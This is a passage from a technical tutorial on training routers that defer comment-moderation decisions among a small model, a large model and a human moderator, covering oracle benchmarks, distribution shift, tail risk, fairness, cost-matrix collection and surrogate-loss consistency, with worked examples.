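A natural benchmark for a router is the hindsight oracle, which sees every expert's answer and then picks the expert with the lowest cost. Its expected cost is E[min_j c_j(x, y)], while the Bayes-optimal router's is E_x[min_j E[c_j(x, y) | x]]. The oracle's expected cost is never higher, because the router has to choose from x alone, before any expert answers.

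Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove that the oracle's cost is at most that of the Bayes-optimal router, whose cost is at most that of the best single expert. A trained router can be worse than all three.

On the website, the oracle would choose the first expert that is right, in the order small model, large model, moderator. When all three are wrong, it would choose the small model, which has no fee. If the experts' mistakes are independent within each kind of comment, the oracle's average cost is about 0.009. The average cost is 0.081 for the best single expert and 0.058 for the best router, so the best router closes only about a third of the gap to the oracle. More training would not close the rest, because no router with the same information could do better.

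The oracle's cost also depends on how often the experts are wrong on the same comments, which the table of accuracies doesn't show. The oracle costs 0.035 if their mistakes overlap as much as the accuracies allow, and 0.003 if they overlap as little as possible. The best router costs 0.058 in every case, because it uses only one answer per comment.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, makes the same point about language models that choose their words partly at random. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. A router that picks one model is right 10% of the time, however accurately it estimates their chances. An oracle that counts the question as solved if any model is right scores 65%, with the difference due entirely to luck.

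To measure this part of the gap, Chen used 30 stored answers to each question from each of 11 open models. Assuming the models' answers are independent, the oracle was more accurate than the best possible single pick by 0.4 percentage points on school mathematics problems, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. Making that pick requires knowing each model's true success rate on each question, which no real router knows.

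Random answers therefore explain only part of the gap between real routers and the oracle. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, and the text has one right answer, then x determines in principle which experts will be right, and a router with unlimited ability to analyse x would match the oracle. Real routers fall short because they can work out so little from the text, so "the best possible router" is only well defined once we specify what information the router uses. If the website's router could tell easy comments from the rest but couldn't separate technical from ambiguous ones, its best policy would be to send everything that isn't easy to the large model, at an average cost of 0.075 instead of 0.058.

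Shihab and colleagues tested routers on eight small open models and four benchmarks. The oracle's accuracy was 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points above that of the best single model, and the best of their routers closed 7.5% to 14.4% of this gap. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the best single model scored 60.7%, the best router 63.0% and the oracle 91.3%. But the oracle would score about 90% even if all eight models guessed at random, because the questions have four options and at least one model would be right that often.

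*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 21 routing methods, which reached similar accuracies well below the oracle's. More training data and larger text encoders helped only modestly. Shihab and colleagues caution that a failed router shows only that this kind of router, trained on this much data, didn't find the information it needed in the question text, not that the information is missing. They can put an upper limit on how well the best possible router could do only when its input is simple and has few possible values, such as a task label.

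### When the mix of inputs changes

D determines how often each kind of input arrives and how accurate each expert is on each kind. Of these, the Bayes-optimal router depends only on the accuracies. Suppose a controversy makes 80% of comments ambiguous, leaving 10% easy and 10% technical. If each expert is as accurate as before on each kind, the small model still has the lowest expected cost on easy comments, the large model on technical ones and the moderator on ambiguous ones. The average cost rises from 0.058 to 0.209, but no other router would do better.

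Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, and the same result holds for predicting numbers. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) notes that the best predictor among all possible functions is the average outcome for each input, which doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. The best predictor within a restricted family of models can depend on those frequencies. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) gives the example of approximating a curve with a straight line. The best line depends on where the inputs are concentrated, because a line that fits one stretch well may fit another badly.

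The most restricted router sends every comment to the same expert. With the original mix of comments, the best choice is the large model, with a deferral loss of 0.081. After the controversy, the large model's loss is 0.346 and the moderator's is 0.251, so the site should switch to the moderator. If easy comments stay twice as common as technical ones, the moderator becomes the better choice when about 54% of comments are ambiguous.

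Most real routers lie between these extremes. The router that can't separate technical from ambiguous comments should send both to the large model at first, when a quarter of them are ambiguous, and both to the moderator once more than 57.5% are. The experts haven't changed, but the large model's accuracy on the combined group falls as the share of ambiguous comments rises. So in practice "accuracy given x" has to mean accuracy given what the router can distinguish.

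The usual remedy is to give more weight in training to examples that resemble the new mix. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a guide for medical researchers, recommends this for models that are too simple to fit the whole range of inputs. Ordinary training is enough for a model that can fit the whole range, if there is plenty of data. Reweighting doesn't help if an expert has changed, for example because a vendor has updated the large model. The best expert for a given input may then be different, and the site needs new records to find out.

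### What an average leaves out

Averaging treats a guaranteed cost of 0.25 as equal to a one-in-four chance of a cost of 1. That is reasonable for a site with thousands of comments a day, but less so for a small clinic that might not survive one large claim.

An average does count rare disasters, but at whatever price the team has set. Suppose one easy-looking comment in 10,000 is a real threat of violence, that both models miss half of these, and that the moderator misses one in 20. At the standard $2 per error, missed threats barely affect the average, and the best router sends all the easy comments to the small model. Sending them all to the moderator instead would cost an extra 0.19 each, or $0.38, and would catch 0.000045 more threats per comment. That is worth it if a missed threat costs more than about $8,400. If the true harm is in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, the router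 that looks best at $2 is badly wrong, but the average would give the right answer if the price were right.

A team that can't name a price can control the tail of the cost distribution directly. A common measure is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) calls this the natural criterion when costly events, such as a shortage that loses a customer, are rare. On the website, the worst 5% of comments cost 0.74 on average under the Bayes-optimal router. Moving the easy comments to the large model reduces that to 0.64 but raises the overall average from 0.058 to 0.064.

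Tail measures are harder to work with because they can't be minimised one input at a time. Suppose the site considered only technical comments and compared the models on their costliest 5%. The small model is wrong on 30% of technical comments, so its worst 5% all cost 1. The large model is wrong on exactly 5%, and each of those mistakes costs 1.02 including the fee. By this measure the small model is slightly better, although it makes six times as many mistakes. The measure makes sense only when applied to all comments together, so the best choice for one kind depends on what the router does with the others.

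A tail measure also does not help with disasters that are absent from the data. In a driving simulation in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a short route past hazards beats a longer, safe one on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. A planner that minimised tail risk took the short route while its data contained no crashes, because it estimated the risk as zero, and avoided that route once the data showed the true crash rate. The method that drove safely throughout considered a range of plausible crash rates instead of a single estimate. A tail measure would make the same mistake at a site whose records contain no missed threats, estimating their risk as zero.

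Hemadri and colleagues combine the two criteria by minimising the average loss with an added penalty when the loss in the worst runs exceeds a limit. The runs differ in random disturbances, such as failing tools. They wanted to avoid routers that have a low average loss but fail badly under unusual conditions.

### Who bears the errors

The average also doesn't show whose comments are misclassified. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, object to training on average loss for this reason. A system trained to reduce its overall error rate may rely more on experts who are biased against one group if they do well enough on everyone else.

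Suppose 10% of the website's easy comments are in a dialect on which the small model is wrong 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the rest. Its overall accuracy on easy comments is still 0.98, as in the table, so a router that can't recognise the dialect still sends all of them to the small model. The error rate on easy comments is then eleven times as high for speakers of that dialect as for everyone else.

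Keswani and colleagues propose two changes to the loss. One gives each group the same total weight, however small the group. The other, called *minimax*, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. In the example, both would move the easy comments to the large model, which is wrong on 1% of comments in each group. This would raise the site's average cost from 0.058 to 0.064.

They tested this on about 25,000 Twitter posts, with 20 simulated experts, most of whom were less accurate on posts in African-American English. Their system weighs the answers of several experts instead of picking one. With the ordinary loss, it was right on 97% of the posts in African-American English but only 89% of the others. With the minimax loss, it was right on 97% and 98%, and overall accuracy rose from 92% to 98%. A system that truly minimised its average error couldn't have lower overall accuracy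 than another, so the ordinary training had evidently stopped well short of that minimum. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much fairness reduces accuracy when training works well.

The effect of reweighting depends on whether the router can recognise the group. If it can, multiplying all of a group's costs by the same number doesn't change which expert is cheapest for any comment, so the Bayes-optimal router stays the same. That router already gives each group the lowest average cost possible with these experts. On the website, a router that could recognise the dialect would send only those easy comments to the large model, which would reduce the group's error rate to 1% and the site's average cost to about 0.053.

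That doesn't settle the objection, because minimizing the cost for each group can still leave the groups with unequal error rates. If the small model were wrong on 2.5% of the dialect comments instead of 11%, it would cost 0.025 on them and the large model 0.03, so the best router would send them to the small model. The site can change this by raising the error charge for that group but not the fees. If it doubled the charge, the small model would cost 0.05 and the large model 0.04, so the comments would go to the large model.

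The alternative is to keep the costs and add a constraint, such as a limit on the difference between the groups' error rates. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) derives the best rule under such constraints. For a classifier working with a human expert, this rule applies a different threshold to each group's scores. These thresholds can differ from the ones that would make the classifier fair on its own, so making the classifier and the expert fair separately doesn't guarantee that the combined system is fair. Applying the rule also requires knowing which group each comment belongs to when it arrives, and a website may not have that information or want to use it.

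## Recording what each expert would have answered

The website's best router depends on how often each expert is right on each kind of comment. A real site doesn't know these rates at first, so it has to estimate them by asking the experts to label past comments and comparing their answers with the correct labels.

### The cost matrix

The standard record is a *cost matrix*, a table with a row for each training input and a column for each expert. The entry in row i and column j is c_j(x_i, y_i), the cost of letting expert j handle input i. At the running example's prices, four rows might look like this:

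| Comment | Small model | Large model | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that fixed it" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| "Kill the parent process first" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| "Nice one, genius" | 1 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| "You again?" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.20 |

The small model misclassifies the technical advice in the second row as a threat, so its entry there is 1. The moderator is the only expert that recognises the third comment as abuse, but also the only one that gets the fourth wrong.

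Standard training needs every entry because its surrogate loss, covered in the next section, has a term for each expert in each row, weighted by that expert's cost. If the site had recorded only the moderator's answer to the first comment, it would know that the answer cost 0.20 but not that the small model would have given the same answer at no cost.

At the running fees, filling in the matrix for 10,000 comments costs nothing for the small model, $400 for the large model and $4,000 for the moderator, or $4,400 in total. About 91% of that pays for roughly 167 hours of the moderator's time. The total excludes the correct labels, which the methods below assume the site already has. If a panel of three people at the moderator's wage each spent a minute on every comment, the labels would cost another $12,000.

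The site should store the experts' answers and token counts as well as the costs. If a vendor changes its prices, the site can recalculate the matrix without querying the experts again.

### Asking at most one expert per comment

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, fill in only part of the matrix. Their method starts with a large set of candidate routers and goes through the labelled comments one at a time:

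1. It picks one expert at random, with equal chances.
2. It compares the remaining candidates on that expert's term in the training loss, which lies between 0 and 1. The largest difference between any two candidates becomes the probability of asking the expert.
3. If it asks, it stores the cost with a weight of 1 divided by the overall probability of that query.
4. It drops every candidate whose weighted average loss is above the lowest one by more than a margin, which shrinks as the method works through more comments.

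Suppose the method picks the moderator for a comment on which the candidates differ by 0.5. The overall probability of querying the moderator was 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the answer gets a weight of 6. Over many comments with the same difference, the method queries the moderator on about one in six and counts each answer six times. The weighted total therefore equals, on average, the total from a full matrix, which makes the estimate *unbiased*. Large weights normally make estimates erratic, but here a weight is large only when the candidates nearly agree. With three experts, the weight times the difference between two candidates is never more than 3.

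DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method keeps the best candidate and ends with a router whose training loss is close to that candidate's. The guarantee is weak for small data sets. With three experts, 2,048 candidates, 10,000 comments and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is 1.38, even though the loss can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would take about 2.5 million comments.

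They also limit the expected number of queries. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit grows with the square root of the number of comments, T, so four times as many comments only doubles it. This holds only when some candidate router has a training loss of zero. Otherwise, the limit also includes a term proportional to T, which increases with the best candidate's loss.

The limit on queries also requires that, for each input, at least one expert has zero cost. On the website, only the small model is free, so the condition fails on the 15.2% of comments that model gets wrong. The estimate is still unbiased, but the theory no longer guarantees a limit on the number of queries.

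The experiments used ten public data sets. Six have two classes (cod-rna, covtype, HIGGS, phishing, shuttle and skin), and the others have three (dna and connect-4), ten (pendigits) and 26 (letter). Each class had its own simulated expert, which was always right on that class and guessed at random on the others. No expert charged a fee, so every input had at least one expert with zero cost. The method matched the accuracy of full-matrix training with roughly 35–40% of the queries on the two-class sets and under 30% on the rest.

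Much of this saving comes from the limit of one query per input, which alone cuts the number of queries to half of the full matrix with two experts and to under 4% with 26. The paper compares the method only with filling in the whole matrix, so it doesn't show how much the disagreement rule improves on asking one random expert about every input.

On the website, the limit would cut the average bill to at most $1,467. Most of that would still go to the moderator, because the method counts queries but doesn't account for their prices. The site could pick the moderator for only one comment in ten, but each of the moderator's answers would then have a weight of at least 10, and the theoretical guarantees would loosen.

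### Predicting a person's answers

Collecting the small model's answers to every input is free and collecting the large model's costs $400, so the site can do both and save money by having the moderator answer only some inputs. Mozannar and Sontag suggested training a model on the inputs a person has answered to predict which others that person would get wrong.

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) developed this into three steps in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*. They first train a network on all the inputs and their correct labels to learn useful features of the task. They then train a small predictor on those features to estimate whether the person would be right on an input. Finally, they fill in the missing answers, using the correct label where the predictor predicts the person would be right and a random wrong label elsewhere.

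The predictor also learns from images that the person hasn't seen. When it is confident about a lightly altered copy of such an image, it is trained to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. A site that routes text would need another way to make altered copies, such as paraphrasing.

In one test, Hemmer and colleagues sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 20 classes. Their simulated experts were right on 60 or 90 of the dataset's 100 finer categories and guessed on the others. With expert answers for only 120 of the 40,000 training images, six per class, a system trained with Mozannar and Sontag's method reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with answers for all of them. On chest X-rays, 12 answers from a real radiologist gave a similar result.

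Reaching 99% of the accuracy achieved with complete records can still mean losing much of the benefit of deferral. If complete records gave 90% accuracy, 99% of that would be 89.1%, and the lost 0.9 points may be a large part of what deferral added. Hemmer and colleagues found no evidence that predicted answers systematically increase bias, but in the X-ray test the differences in accuracy between age groups grew by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points with all three deferral methods they tried.

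Predicting an expert's missing answers works only if the expert's mistakes follow a pattern that the inputs reveal. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) simulated two experts who each mislabelled half of the images in ten of CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses. They scored each system by its accuracy, averaged over different shares of work for the classifier. With complete records, the score was 75.4. With 70% of the answers missing, it was 67.7 when training ignored an expert on images that the expert hadn't labelled, and 65.5 to 66.5 when the missing answers were predicted before training, depending on the prediction method. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor result of prediction to the random errors, because similar images didn't get similar answers.

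Their own method scored 71.2. It estimates the missing answers and which expert suits each input, retrains the router and its models of the experts on those estimates, and then repeats both steps. Errors in the predicted answers can therefore still be corrected after the router starts training. However, the method trains a separate model of each expert, which takes a lot of computation when there are many experts.

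On MiceBone, an image set with eight human annotators, Nguyen and colleagues' method scored 83.1 with 70% of the answers missing, while training on complete records scored 79.6. They explain that the annotators' accuracy differed between the training and test images, so a router could learn to rely on whoever happened to look best in training. The higher score is therefore not evidence that missing answers help.

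Later work shares information between experts. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) summarise each expert from a few sample answers, then use the summary to predict that expert's missing answers and to adapt the router to new experts. On three data sets, training on the predicted answers quickly approached the performance of an ideal benchmark.

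In the running example, a few hundred answers would be enough. If the moderator labels 300 random comments for $120, about 30 of them are ambiguous, so the moderator's estimated accuracy on ambiguous comments has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The moderator's cost advantage over the large model on those comments is 0.17, more than four times the standard error. If the advantage were only 0.02, getting the standard error down to half of that, 0.01, would take about 475 ambiguous comments, or 4,750 random ones. The site could save money by choosing more comments that look ambiguous. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* develops methods for selecting which inputs the person should answer.

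### Fewer answers from language models

With N questions and M language models, a full matrix takes N × M model runs, and its cost can outweigh the router's savings for a long time. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, measure this delay by dividing the cost of the records by the router's saving per question. The website's router saves $0.046 per comment compared with using the large model for everything, so the site would recover the cost of a $4,400 matrix after about 95,700 comments, or nearly ten days at 10,000 a day. Filling in both model columns and buying 300 answers from the moderator would cost $520, recovered after about 11,300 comments.

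Lai and colleagues' method, SaveRouter, groups similar questions and runs only a few models on each question. It favours models that have done well on the group so far and those it has rarely tried there. It then estimates how well each model does on each group. Where it has few results for a model on a group, it relies on general patterns across groups and models.

Questions within a group also differ, so SaveRouter trains a correction for individual questions on the gap between each result and the group's estimate. It leaves a question's own result out of the group's total before calculating the gap, because including it would pull the estimate toward that result and make the gap too small.

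On four benchmarks, SaveRouter used 33–41% of the available results. It matched the quality of the best single model at a lower running cost than any other router tested, and recovered its initial expense 1.9 to 9.5 times sooner than the fastest router trained on full records. On LLMRouterBench, it broke even after 5,300 questions instead of 11,500. These figures include only the cost of running the models, so a team that pays people to grade the answers would take longer to break even.

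Choosing the models at random recovered the expense sooner, after 3,800 questions, but the resulting router cost 30% of the best single model's price to run, compared with 23% for SaveRouter. By these figures, SaveRouter becomes cheaper overall after about 22,000 questions.

### The bias in a running system's log

A site that already routes comments has a free log, but each entry contains only the chosen expert's answer. Suppose the website has been using its best router. In its log, the small model is right on 98% of its comments, and the large model and the moderator are right on 95% of theirs. These averages are misleading because the small model handled only the easy comments. A router trained on them would send every comment to the small model, which is free and appears to be the most accurate, and the average cost would rise from 0.058 to 0.152.

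Comparing the experts separately on each kind of comment doesn't solve the problem, because the small model answered none of the ambiguous comments in the log. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual corrections assume every case had some chance of entering the data. When that assumption fails, a model has to extrapolate and may be wrong. A router that keeps learning from its own log can also make the gap permanent. Montreuil and colleagues point out in their work on correcting answers that poor early results can stop a system from consulting a useful expert, so it gets no new data on that expert.

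The standard remedy is to send some comments to a random expert. If the website does this with 5% of its 10,000 daily comments, each of those 500 comments costs 0.158 on average instead of 0.058. The extra 0.10 is worth $0.20, so random routing adds $100 a day in fees and mistakes.

Alternatively, the site can keep using the router's choice and ask the other two experts in the background. This adds about $0.39 per comment in fees and takes more of the moderator's time, but it produces a complete row of the matrix, and users never see the extra mistakes. With either method, the site has to find the correct label for each of these comments.

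Random routing makes *inverse-probability weighting* possible. This method weights each logged cost by 1 divided by the probability that the system would choose that expert for that comment. With 5% random routing, an ambiguous comment reaches the small model with probability 0.05/3, or 1 in 60, so each such result counts 60 times. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, because a day with 1,000 ambiguous comments yields only about 17 results from the small model.

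*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) clips the probabilities at 0.05 to limit the weights, because small probabilities can make training unstable. On the website, this would reduce the weight of 60 to 20. The estimates would be steadier, but the small model's results on ambiguous comments would count only a third as much as they should.

The site should log each choice along with its probability. *Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) distinguishes logs whose choice rule is known from those whose rule is unknown. When the rule is unknown, the site has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in the estimates carry over into the weights.

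Weighting also fails if the choices depended on information missing from the log. For example, moderators might have picked comments from threads they had already read. In simulations in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the more such hidden information influenced which cases had known outcomes, the further a model trained only on those cases fell behind one trained on all cases. Inverse-probability weighting couldn't correct the bias. The paper's method instead relies on cases reaching decision-makers at random, which the site could arrange by assigning comments to moderators by lot.

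A router that learns while in service accumulates extra cost from its random choices. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method's total extra cost compared with the best fixed router grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T inputs, or √T under a further condition. With eight times as many inputs, the limit is about 4 times as high in the first case and 2.8 times as high in the second.

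### Keeping the experts' training data out

Even a complete matrix is misleading if the experts were trained on the inputs it covers. Suppose the small model was trained on 20,000 past comments and now labels 99% of each kind correctly, including the technical and ambiguous ones. In a matrix built from those comments, its average cost is 0.01 on every kind, which is lower than either other expert's fee. The router would therefore send it every comment, and the average cost on new comments would be 0.152.

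The site can avoid this by dividing its labelled comments into four parts: one to train the small model, one to build the matrix and train the router, one to choose the router's settings and one for the final test. The test part should contain the moderator's real answers, because with predicted ones the test would partly measure how well the router agrees with the predictor.

If labels are scarce, the site can divide the comments into five parts, train the small model on four, record its answers on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. This makes every comment usable for the matrix, but it requires training the model five times. The recorded answers also come from models trained on only 80% of the comments, so they may make the final model look slightly worse than it is.

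Related inputs belong in the same part of the data split. Hemmer and colleagues divided their X-rays by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The website should likewise keep each thread together, since a model trained on half a thread may recognise the rest.

The site usually can't check what a rented language model was trained on, so comments posted after the model's release are the safest to include in the matrix. Any comments used as examples in the model's prompt should be left out.

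## Training a router over fixed experts

Once the cost matrix is ready, the site can train the router on it. A neural-network router can have millions of internal numbers, and the standard way to adjust so many at once is *gradient descent*, which needs a loss that changes smoothly. The deferral loss doesn't change smoothly, so training minimises a smooth substitute called the *surrogate loss*.

### Why the deferral loss can't guide training

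Most routers score each expert and pick the one with the highest score. Gradient descent works out whether slightly increasing each of the router's parameters would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a router gives the abusive comment "Nice one, genius" a score of 1.2 for the small model, 0.9 for the large model and 0.7 for the moderator. It picks the small model, which mislabels the comment at a cost of 1. Raising the moderator's score to 0.8 or 1.1 doesn't change the router's choice, so the cost stays at 1. When the score passes 1.2, the router switches to the moderator and the cost drops to 0.20. The slope of the loss is zero on both sides of this jump and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent doesn't change the moderator's score.

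### From the deferral loss to a surrogate

The way out starts with some algebra. Write p for the number of experts. The router either picks expert k or it doesn't, so 1[r(x) = k] = 1 − 1[r(x) ≠ k], and the deferral loss becomes

L = Σ_k c_k − Σ_k c_k · 1[r(x) ≠ k]

The router always leaves exactly p − 1 experts unpicked, so Σ_k 1[r(x) ≠ k] = p − 1. Adding this sum and subtracting p − 1 changes nothing, and gives

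L = Σ_k (1 − c_k) · 1[r(x) ≠ k] + Σ_k c_k − (p − 1)

Suppose all three experts get a comment right, at costs of 0, 0.02 and 0.20. If the router picks the large model, the first sum is 1 + 0.80 = 1.80, and 1.80 + 0.22 − 2 = 0.02, which is the large model's cost.

The last two terms are the same whichever expert the router picks, so training can ignore them. What remains is a penalty for each expert the router passes over, and the penalty is larger for cheaper experts. Ordinary classifiers have the same kind of penalty for missing the right label, and the usual smooth replacement for it is the *logistic loss*. It first turns the scores s_1, ..., s_p into positive shares that add up to 1,

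q_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and then replaces 1[r(x) ≠ k] with −log q_k. If the router passes over expert k, some other expert has at least as large a share, so q_k is at most 1/2 and −log q_k is at least 0.69. A router therefore can't have a low surrogate loss while passing over experts with large weights. The result is

Φ = −Σ_k (1 − c_k) · log q_k

Mao and colleagues introduced this surrogate for fixed experts in 2023. In their version, the first-stage classifier has a weight of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and its score stays fixed during training. Fixing one score doesn't limit the possible shares, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

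If a weight is negative, training can lower the surrogate without limit by pushing that expert's share towards zero. The site therefore has to divide every cost by 1.20 first, or subtract the costs from 1.20 instead of 1.

The number each cost is subtracted from can differ between comments, as long as it is the same for every expert on one comment. In their 2026 paper on imbalanced experts, Cortes and colleagues prove a version that uses the sum of all the experts' costs on the comment, so each expert's weight is the sum of the *other* experts' costs. We call these *row-sum weights*, and we call 1 − c_k/1.20 *fixed-scale weights*.

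### The training procedure

With fixed-scale weights, the site would train its router like this:

1. Divide every entry in the cost matrix by 1.20, the highest cost any expert can have.
2. Subtract each result from 1 to get a weight for each comment and expert.
3. Turn each comment into a list of numbers, for example with a small pretrained language model, and have the router compute three scores from the list.
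4. Convert the scores into shares and calculate the surrogate loss, averaged over a few hundred comments.
5. Move the router's internal numbers a small step in the direction that lowers this average, then continue with the next few hundred comments, going through the whole matrix many times.
6. At regular intervals, calculate the true average cost of the router's picks on held-out comments, and keep the version with the lowest cost.
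7. In service, send each new comment to the expert with the highest score.

These steps need nothing from an expert except its answers and its bills, so the website can include a language model that it rents.

### One comment, two sets of weights

On an ambiguous comment that only the moderator labels correctly, the costs are 1, 1.02 and 0.20. The two kinds of weights give:

| | Small model | Large model | Moderator |
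|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Row-sum weight | 1.22 | 1.20 | 2.02 |
| Share at the minimum | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Fixed-scale weight | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Share at the minimum | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The slope of the surrogate determines the shares. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* gives the slope with respect to expert k's score as W·q_k − w_k, where q_k is the expert's share, w_k is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. The slope is zero when q_k = w_k/W, so training on this comment alone would move each expert's share towards its fraction of the total weight.

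Both sets of weights favour the moderator, but row-sum weights do so much less strongly. Two experts are wrong, so the row sum is 2.22, compared with the fixed scale of 1.20. The larger value adds the same amount to every expert's weight, which pulls the shares towards one third each. On a comment that all three experts get right, the row sum is only 0.22, and row-sum weights separate the experts more than fixed-scale weights do. The shares are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 with row-sum weights, and 0.36, 0.35 and 0.30 with fixed-scale weights.

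Mao and colleagues' 2023 family also includes a surrogate that replaces the indicator with 1 − q_k instead of −log q_k. Up to a constant, this equals the average cost of a router that picks expert k at random with probability q_k, which is closer to the site's objective. But a router trained on it can learn very slowly, because the correction gets weaker the worse the router's starting point is. Suppose the moderator's share on the ambiguous comment is 0.01 and the two models split the rest. With fixed-scale weights, the slope for the moderator's score is −0.82 under the logistic loss and about −0.007 under this surrogate.

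### Why minimising the surrogate finds the right expert

The router can't tell which ambiguous comments only the moderator will get right. It has to give the same shares to all comments that look alike, so the average weight over those comments determines the result. With fixed-scale weights, the average for expert k given x is

E[w_k | x] = 1 − C_k(x)/1.20

where C_k(x) is the expert's expected cost, as before. With row-sum weights, it is the expected sum of all the costs minus C_k(x). In both cases the average weight is a number shared by all experts minus a multiple of the expert's own expected cost, so the expert with the lowest expected cost has the highest average weight. It therefore gets the largest share and the router picks it, as the Bayes-optimal router would.

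For ambiguous comments, the expected costs of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.25 give fixed-scale weights of 0.58, 0.65 and 0.79, and shares of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. The moderator leads by much less than on the single comment above, but the router's choice depends only on their order.

The lead can be very small. On easy comments, the small model's share is 0.353 and the large model's is 0.350. With fixed-scale weights, the lowest possible surrogate loss for the whole website is 2.851, and a router that ignores the comment and always picks the large model can reach 2.857. The full benefit of routing is 0.023 per comment, but it lowers the surrogate loss by only 0.2%, so step 6 also tracks the true cost.

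With row-sum weights, the figures are 0.980 and 1.021, a difference of about 4%. Fixed-scale weights have the largest total on comments that every expert gets right, where the choice of expert hardly matters. Row-sum weights are small on those comments, so the comments where some expert fails count for more. For the website, this is a good reason to prefer row-sum weights, even though they look worse on the single ambiguous comment.

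Cortes and colleagues use row-sum weights in a method called MILD, which also adjusts the margin by which each expert's score must lead before the loss becomes small. On image benchmarks, MILD had a lower deferral loss than the 2023 surrogate in all 42 comparisons. With three real networks as experts and no fees, for example, the loss on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.117 to 0.106. The tests changed the weights and the margins together, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

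### Three kinds of guarantee

The argument above assumes unlimited data and a router that can assign any shares to any input. Theorists distinguish three claims about what a surrogate guarantees. In what follows, R(r) is the expected deferral loss and R_Φ(r) is the expected surrogate loss. H is the class of routers that training can reach, such as every setting of one network's weights, and a star marks the lowest achievable value.

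*Bayes-consistency* means that any sequence of routers whose surrogate loss approaches the lowest value possible for any function also approaches the lowest possible deferral loss:

R_Φ(r_n) → R_Φ* implies R(r_n) → R*

A *consistency bound* for H limits how far a router's deferral loss can be above the best in its class, given how far its surrogate loss is above the best in the class:

R(r) − R*_H + M ≤ Γ(R_Φ(r) − R*_Φ,H + M_Φ)

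Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. M and M_Φ measure the extra loss from having to use one router in the class for all inputs, and they are zero if the class is flexible enough.

*Realizable consistency* means that if some router in H has zero deferral loss, then minimising the surrogate within H also finds a router with zero deferral loss:

min over H of R(r) = 0, and r̂ minimises R_Φ over H, imply R(r̂) = 0

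A consistency bound implies Bayes-consistency. It doesn't imply realizable consistency, because M_Φ can be above zero even when a perfect router exists.

### How much a bound promises

For the logistic surrogate and a fully flexible router, Cortes and colleagues prove that a router whose surrogate loss is ε above the minimum has a deferral loss at most √(2ε) above the minimum. This bound guarantees some of the website's gain of 0.023 per comment from routing only if √(2ε) is below 0.023, which requires ε below 0.023²/2, or about 0.0003. Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed gap requires dividing ε by four.

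The bound is also pessimistic. The router that always picks the large model has a surrogate excess of about 0.006 with fixed-scale weights, so the formula allows a deferral loss up to 0.11 above the minimum. The actual excess on the same rescaled costs is 0.019. The bound guarantees that training the surrogate loss to its minimum also minimizes the deferral loss, but the site still has to test its router on held-out comments to know how well it works.

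In 2025, Mao and colleagues proved tighter bounds for problems where the two best experts rarely have nearly equal expected costs. In the most favourable case, the gap between them is always at least some number γ, and the bound grows in proportion to ε instead of its square root. The website meets this condition, but its smallest gap, on easy comments, is only 0.01. Combining this gap with the square-root bound limits the excess to 2ε/0.01 = 200ε, which improves on √(2ε) only when ε is below 0.00005, so the router must already be nearly perfect.

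### What was missing in 2023

The 2023 surrogate has consistency bounds, which imply Bayes-consistency. It has realizable consistency only if each expert's cost is a constant fee, regardless of its answer. This guarantee applies to almost no problems, because if every fee is above zero, a system can reach zero loss only if it never defers and its first-stage classifier is never wrong.

The proof doesn't extend to costs that depend on errors, because of the weights. Suppose two experts are both free and both right on some comment. The weights 1 − c_k are then both 1, which pulls the two shares towards one half. If the router has limited capacity, this can worsen its choices on other comments where only one expert is right. With row-sum weights, both weights are 0, so the comment doesn't affect training.

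For two experts, Mao and colleagues proved in 2025 that a surrogate equivalent to row-sum weighting has both realizable consistency and consistency bounds. The class of routers only has to be closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a router's scores by a constant gives another router in the class. Linear models and many neural networks meet this condition.

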